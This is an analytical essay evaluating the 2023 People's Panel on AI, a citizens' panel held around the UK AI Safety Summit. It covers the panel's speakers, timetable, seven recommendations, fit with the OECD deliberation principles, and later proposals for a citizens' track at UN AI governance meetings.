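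Many of the speakers had something to gain. Ahead of the Summit, Clegg compared fears about AI to past "moral panic" over video games, radio and the bicycle, and warned against premature calls for regulation. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports that he was speaking at an unnamed event in London, so the members may not have heard him. Clegg's employer, Meta, was developing its own AI models and had an obvious interest in light regulation. Hogg also describes Clegg as one of a minority of technology executives who backed AI unreservedly. Others, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, had publicly warned of its dangers, so any members who took Clegg's view to be the industry's were misled.

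Speakers with a stake in the issue are acceptable if each side gets equal time, as in Oregon. In London the balance depended on who happened to be on stage and whom the organisers brought in afterwards, and it looks poor on two subjects. One was public participation. The members heard the case for it at Wednesday's session and probably again from Schaake on Thursday, while the opposing view seems to have come up mostly as a put-down. Janet, another member, remembered someone suggesting in one session that ordinary citizens can't understand AI. Nobody appears to have raised the stronger objections, such as what these panels cost or why eleven unelected people should have more influence than everyone else.

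The other was the Summit's own subject. Judging by their affiliations, none of the speakers named in the bulletins specialised in catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The members were in a much better position to judge the Fringe than the Summit. For the Summit, they had to rely mainly on its published outputs, which gave the delegates' conclusions without most of the arguments behind them. The Bletchley Declaration, the agreement between the governments at the Summit, came out on Wednesday. Most of Thursday's meetings were behind closed doors, and the government's summaries of them appeared that day, so the members had at most one evening and one morning to take them in.

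One advantage of joining a real conference instead of a purpose-built programme was that the members could affect it. According to Open Future, Davies has argued that simply letting a different audience into the room changes the arguments that experts use. The question at the public voice session is a small example, since the speakers had to hear it in public.

### Deliberation at speed

Connected by Data wrote on Thursday that members had been able to offer informed views after "just six or so hours of discussion of AI". They had spent the rest of the time listening, trying out tools and moving between venues. Wednesday's work ran into the evening, and Thursday included two Fringe sessions, a deliberation session, a panel of experts and the postcards. Janet found the week exhausting. She said the members "didn't stop talking about AI", and some woke at 3am to write down questions for the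 next day. This shows their commitment, but it also suggests that the timetable left them too little time to think.

Henrietta Hopkins, who had worried about the short timetable, said afterwards that she had stuck strongly to the principles of deliberation and that none had been "thrown out with the speed". She thought the pace created momentum and the intensity of the week helped members to trust one another. Margaret's account supports the point about trust, describing people who "came together as strangers, and parted as friends". But Hopkins was assessing her own firm's work, and the short timetable could have left less time for each principle even if the panel kept to them all.

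The fast pace probably harmed the panel's ability to get answers to new questions most. Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends, so its organisers had time between meetings to find speakers on subjects that members had raised, while the People's Panel had one night. On Wednesday, members complained that the Fringe's examples of AI being used for climate action felt very limited. Thursday's programme, as Connected by Data described it, had no session on climate, and on Friday members still listed a "meaningful focus on AI and climate" among the things they had wanted to hear more about.

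## Presenting the recommendations and judging the process

The members presented their conclusions for about 15 minutes to an audience at Friends House and on Zoom. Davies reports that people from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google and elsewhere then responded. All four named organisations were partners of the Fringe, Google through its laboratory DeepMind. Davies does not name any minister or civil servant among those who responded, or say how many people attended.

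Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, said this was the most important of the week's AI events for him to attend. He said some of the members' points were already "very much part of the debate", and called the need to involve people the crucial one. Connected by Data quotes an anonymous attendee who liked the recommendation about work because it was "specific and tangible with training and taxes". Another found it "very humbling" to hear eleven people talk about jobs, education and a disabled neighbour, and realised how absorbed in detail experts get.

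Davies then asked everyone in the room and online what had resonated with them, what the recommendations implied, which messages they could commit to championing, and how they could embed public voice in their own work. He promised to collect the answers and share them with the members. The commitment he asked for was light, since a person can champion a message without acting on it, and he set no date for anyone to report back. His later bulletins don't list any pledges.

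### What the panel recommended

The seven recommendations, in shortened form, were:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A UK system of governance with citizens at its heart, in which round tables of specialists supply evidence and work with government and citizens on decisions.
3. Awareness-raising about AI at school, at home, at work and in the community, covering risks such as social media addiction as well as opportunities.
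4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training, perhaps paid for from a "tax pot" of employer contributions.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the People's Panel going.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

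In recommendations 1, 2 and 5, the members explicitly asked for a role for citizens, which is unsurprising because the organisers had asked them to envision one. In support of number 5, they pointed out that citizens already do jury service and so are "trusted to make life-impacting and significant decisions". This is a good answer to the charge that ordinary people can't handle hard questions, but a weaker argument for keeping the same eleven people on, because courts dismiss jurors after the trial.

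The tax pot and the flight recorder are the most concrete ideas on the list, and both became less precise when retold. When Tennison and Davies reproduce the recommendation on work, they leave out the tax pot, which had impressed the attendee at Friends House. The members also wanted AI models to have an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which stores data that investigators can examine after a crash. It would protect intellectual property, but people could share it "openly when things go wrong". The AI Fringe report's chapter on the panel, which Connected by Data edited, instead describes a tamper-proof record available to investigators and inquiries when that is in the public interest. A company would probably find this second version much easier to accept.

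The same chapter reports that the members called for laws "with teeth" and asked why the UK was not following the European Union towards binding rules. One member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" Yet none of the seven recommendations explicitly asks for binding law, so a policymaker who saw only the list could have missed the demand. Either it was lost in Friday's drafting or the members took it to be part of "governance".

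### Where two of the recommendations came from

The recommendation on work is the easiest to trace. On the introductory call, members asked whether AI would affect who has a job. On Thursday they heard the Fringe's session on the future of work and discussed how to respond to AI's effects on employment. That evening, one of their postcards from 2028 described a world in which people who had lost their jobs "are not forgotten". By Friday, the wording had become "no-one is left behind". The employer-funded tax pot doesn't appear in any of the earlier bulletins, so it could have come from a speaker, a member or Friday morning's discussion.

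The recommendation on awareness combines two separate worries, with social media addiction as its example of a risk. Members had raised social media algorithms on the first call and again on Tuesday. On Wednesday, according to Davies, they talked about teaching people from a young age to understand and question AI. In one of Thursday's postcards, good education had made the future "not frightening". Davies chose highlights rather than keeping minutes, so this reconstruction is plausible but may leave out ideas that members tried and dropped.

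### The panel's review of the Summit and the Fringe

On Friday morning the members also assessed how well the two events had represented the public's concerns.

| Glad to hear | Wanted to hear more about |
|---|---|
| Creative industries, education, jobs and elections | AI and climate |
| The Bletchley Declaration's recognition of safety, and comparisons with nuclear power and airlines | The power technologists hold, and who should have it |
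| The need for regulation and governance | Current harms, particularly through social media |
| The politics of AI, and that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea | Practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction |
| | How to involve citizens, and democracy at all levels |

The request about weapons is modest evidence that the members were not just repeating their hosts' views. Connected by Data had co-ordinated an open letter that week criticising the Summit as too concerned with speculative, distant risks. The members agreed that present harms deserved more attention, but they also wanted more practical detail on a catastrophic one.

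Neither weapons nor climate made it into the seven recommendations, so the review usefully supplements them. It was also the part of the week's work closest to what a "deliberative review" is meant to produce.

### How the process compares with the OECD's principles

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, studied close to 300 deliberative processes and drew eleven principles from them in 2020. Chwalisz sets them out in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*. They are written for public authorities that commission such processes, so a campaign group's project was bound to fit them imperfectly. Six matter most here.

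| Principle | What the OECD asks for | The People's Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A clear task tied to a defined public problem, phrased as a neutral question | Partly met: clear tasks, but a very broad subject |
| Accountability | A public commitment by the authority to respond or act, then progress reports | Not met: no authority commissioned it |
| Representativeness | A stratified random sample, with an equal opportunity for everyone to be selected | Partly met: stratified, but drawn from an opt-in list |
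| Information | Varied evidence, a chance to question speakers, and some experts chosen by the members | Partly met: members questioned speakers, but it is unclear whether they chose any |
| Time | At least four full days in person, unless the organisers can justify fewer | Not met in full |
| Evaluation | Anonymous feedback from members and an internal review; an independent evaluation for some processes | Independent evaluation done; the rest unclear |

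The result on time seems fair, because the members had about three days together in person, plus the two-hour call, although everyone describes the panel as lasting four days. They spent Tuesday morning travelling, and Davies called that day "our first half-day". On Friday they had one morning before the presentation. The OECD allows a shorter process when it is justified, and the organisers could fairly point to the Fringe's dates. But the OECD also recommends time between meetings for reflection, and a single week in London had little room for that.

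The organisers did have a plain question. As Davies put it on the event page for the presentation, they wanted to know what priorities members of the public had for the future governance of AI. The question is reasonably neutral but very broad, covering everything from school software to weapons. A narrower question, such as what the UK should do about AI in hiring, would have given eleven people a better chance of producing something a department could use.

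Before the week began, Davies invited readers to volunteer as expert witnesses. The OECD's principle goes further by letting members choose some of the experts and advocates. None of the bulletins mentions a speaker the members had asked for.

The panel's evaluation went beyond what the OECD expects of a short process. But the evaluator both assessed the project and helped the team adjust it during the week. This is common and often useful, but it makes the evaluator partly responsible for the project being evaluated. Connected by Data also quoted the evaluator's praise for the "energy and enthusiasm" of the team and panel on Thursday, before there were any recommendations to judge.

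Some of the other five principles can't be checked from the bulletins and the partners' web pages. The OECD wants members to have the final say over the wording of their recommendations, and it encourages organisers to pay them and help with care costs. Davies does not say whether either happened. The organisers seem to have followed the privacy principle more closely. The Fringe report gives full names for seven members and only first names for the other four, which suggests that members could choose how they were named.

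The most serious failure is on accountability. The organisers could not have required a government department to reply, though they could have fixed most of the other shortcomings with a few more weeks and a larger budget.

### Did it work?

Connected by Data's later account says the results "prove" that the public can understand AI quickly, at fairly low cost and with meaningful outcomes, but the evidence is too weak for that word. As with the reported shift from fear to hope, it is mostly impressions and selected quotations, along with, in this case, compliments from people who chose to attend the presentation. Many members clearly enjoyed and valued the week, and Janet said a number of them called it "life changing". But none of these accounts includes a measurement of what members knew or felt before and after, and the independent evaluation is the obvious place to look for one.

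The organisers could easily have used the lottery to get better evidence, by sending the same short questionnaire, before and after the week, to the members and to some of the hundreds of volunteers who were not picked. Differences between the two groups would have been easier to attribute to the panel, as in the Oregon study of Citizens' Statements. With eleven members, though, only a large change would have been distinguishable from chance.

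A second claim, in the Fringe report, is that the members added insights and recommendations that "would otherwise be absent" from the debate. The rest of that report makes this doubtful. In their own chapters, the academics also ask for retraining, the civil society contributors for public participation in AI policy, and the industry contributors for broader involvement in discussions about AI. Some of this overlap is by design, because the editors organised the chapters around regulation, skills and adoption. Still, Walker seems right that some of the points were already part of the debate. The new element was mostly who was making them. That can matter politically, since a minister may find it easier to dismiss a demand for public participation from a campaign group than from a retired engineer and a tearoom owner.

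The civil society chapter shows how the panel's recommendations can be used as evidence, and how that can go wrong. The chapter, to which Connected by Data contributed, states that the public wants AI regulation. It cites two surveys and the panel's recommendation to put citizens at the heart of decisions. The surveys are evidence about regulation, but the recommendation comes from eleven people and is about who should take part in governance.

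### Being heard and changing policy

Davies reports that two weeks after the presentation, most of the members had committed to staying involved, and techUK had given two of them a place in the opening plenary of its Digital Ethics Summit in London on 6 December 2023. Janet and Sharif presented the recommendations there and talked with techUK's Sue Daley. techUK probably invited them partly because Walker had been at Friends House. In January, Janet spoke at a regional conference on AI in education at Truro High School, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7*, and several members joined a workshop on technology in schools.

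The members also kept meeting monthly on Zoom. The organisers had not planned for this and committed staff time only until the end of March 2024, while they looked for sponsors. The fifth recommendation was the one that Connected by Data could partly carry out by itself, and it did so for about five months.

Later advisory work probably brought some members closer to government. Responsible AI UK's Public Voices in AI programme commissioned Connected by Data to run a six-person advisory panel from mid-2024 to March 2025. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* says the commission followed "our success with the People's Panel on AI". Three of the six, Margaret, Sharif and Adam, share first names with members of the 2023 panel and are probably the same people, since the programme recruited people with past experience of public engagement on AI. In November 2024 the group commented on officials'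 early design ideas for the government's "Digital Centre of Government". Connected by Data doesn't report what the officials did with the comments.

The group had a clearer effect on the researchers it advised. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* credits the group's advice for the decision to publish findings as a webtoon, a comic made to be read online. This is a small result, but it is unusual because the decision is specific and the decision-maker says where the idea came from.

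None of the organisers' or partners' accounts mentions a government reply to the seven recommendations. The closest thing is the foreword to the Fringe report, which welcomes the fact that the government's response to the consultation on its AI white paper reflected some issues raised at the Fringe, including bias, privacy and skills. The foreword does not credit the panel, and the government had been working on those issues before the panel existed. Open Future admired the project but found it hard to imagine a direct political impact from all the recommendations such exercises were producing around the world. It thought the exercises were more valuable for shifting the debate and bringing powerholders, experts and the public into contact.

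### From a one-off review to a citizens' track

Connected by Data concluded that others should copy the panel. It asked event hosts to budget for deliberative reviews, sponsors to set money aside for independent facilitators, and decision-makers to treat the reviews as a key input. In 2024 Davies co-wrote a paper on options for involving citizens worldwide in AI governance. The paper set out five approaches, as Davies and Colom (2025) explain in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*. One is a citizens' review of global meetings, essentially the People's Panel on a larger scale. Another would put citizen rapporteurs in the rooms where the discussions take place, access that the panel's members in London never had.

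By then Davies and Colom wanted a permanent way to bring citizens' voices into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations was setting up this annual meeting, which was first held in Geneva in July 2026. Their idea became a proposed "citizens' track", modelled partly on a similar effort at the UN climate talks. It would connect local discussions of AI around the world to the Dialogue and to the AI summit due in Geneva in 2027 through "docking points", such as a chance to comment on the agenda beforehand or a slot on the main programme. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* announced a white paper on the plan, which its authors launched at an official side event of the Dialogue.

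Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cites the People's Panel as a model for live link-ups in which citizens question experts at the Dialogue. He also says that the panel's recommendations "added depth to the discussions of the main Summit". The members presented them the day after the Summit ended, so they can't have done so directly. In Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), Davies lists the panel among several earlier projects behind the citizens' track, and adds that each partner could probably produce a similar list.

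In 2026 a University of Edinburgh report urged the UK government to set up a standing, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. This resembles the panel's second and fifth recommendations, but it seems to have arisen independently, since the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* doesn't mention the panel. The recommendation came out of a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public.

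### One-off reviews or permanent bodies

Connected by Data argues for the one-off review on the grounds that a summit draws people's attention. A small panel can use that attention at short notice, with new members each time, and at a much lower cost than a permanent institution.

The argument for permanence is largely about follow-up. Davies wants a standing citizens' track to follow how public input has affected the discussions and to report this to the people who took part. Nobody at the People's Panel had this job once its staff time ran out. Chwalisz, in *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy*, describes public authorities that increasingly build deliberation into their structures instead of running one-off exercises.

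Permanent bodies also have problems. If the same people stay, they become experienced insiders and gradually stop resembling the public they came from. This has arguably begun to happen to three of the London members. Rotating the members by lottery would solve this, but it would not be "retaining the People's Panel". Funding is another difficulty, and Davies and Colom acknowledge that AI companies may co-opt citizen input if they pay for it. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) lists further doubts that participants raised at the first workshop of the citizens' track project, which began in March 2026. Some objected that the word "citizen" can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others feared that engagement would reach only people who already had the interest, time and money to take part, and some distrusted the UN itself.

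Making the London panel permanent would not by itself have given it the guaranteed reply it lacked. If no minister has to respond, a standing assembly's recommendations could go unanswered every year. Even a single panel of eleven, if it had a written promise of a reply, would at least find out why the government had said no. The hosts of the 2027 summit in Geneva should be asked to promise a public response, by a set date, to whatever the citizens recommend.
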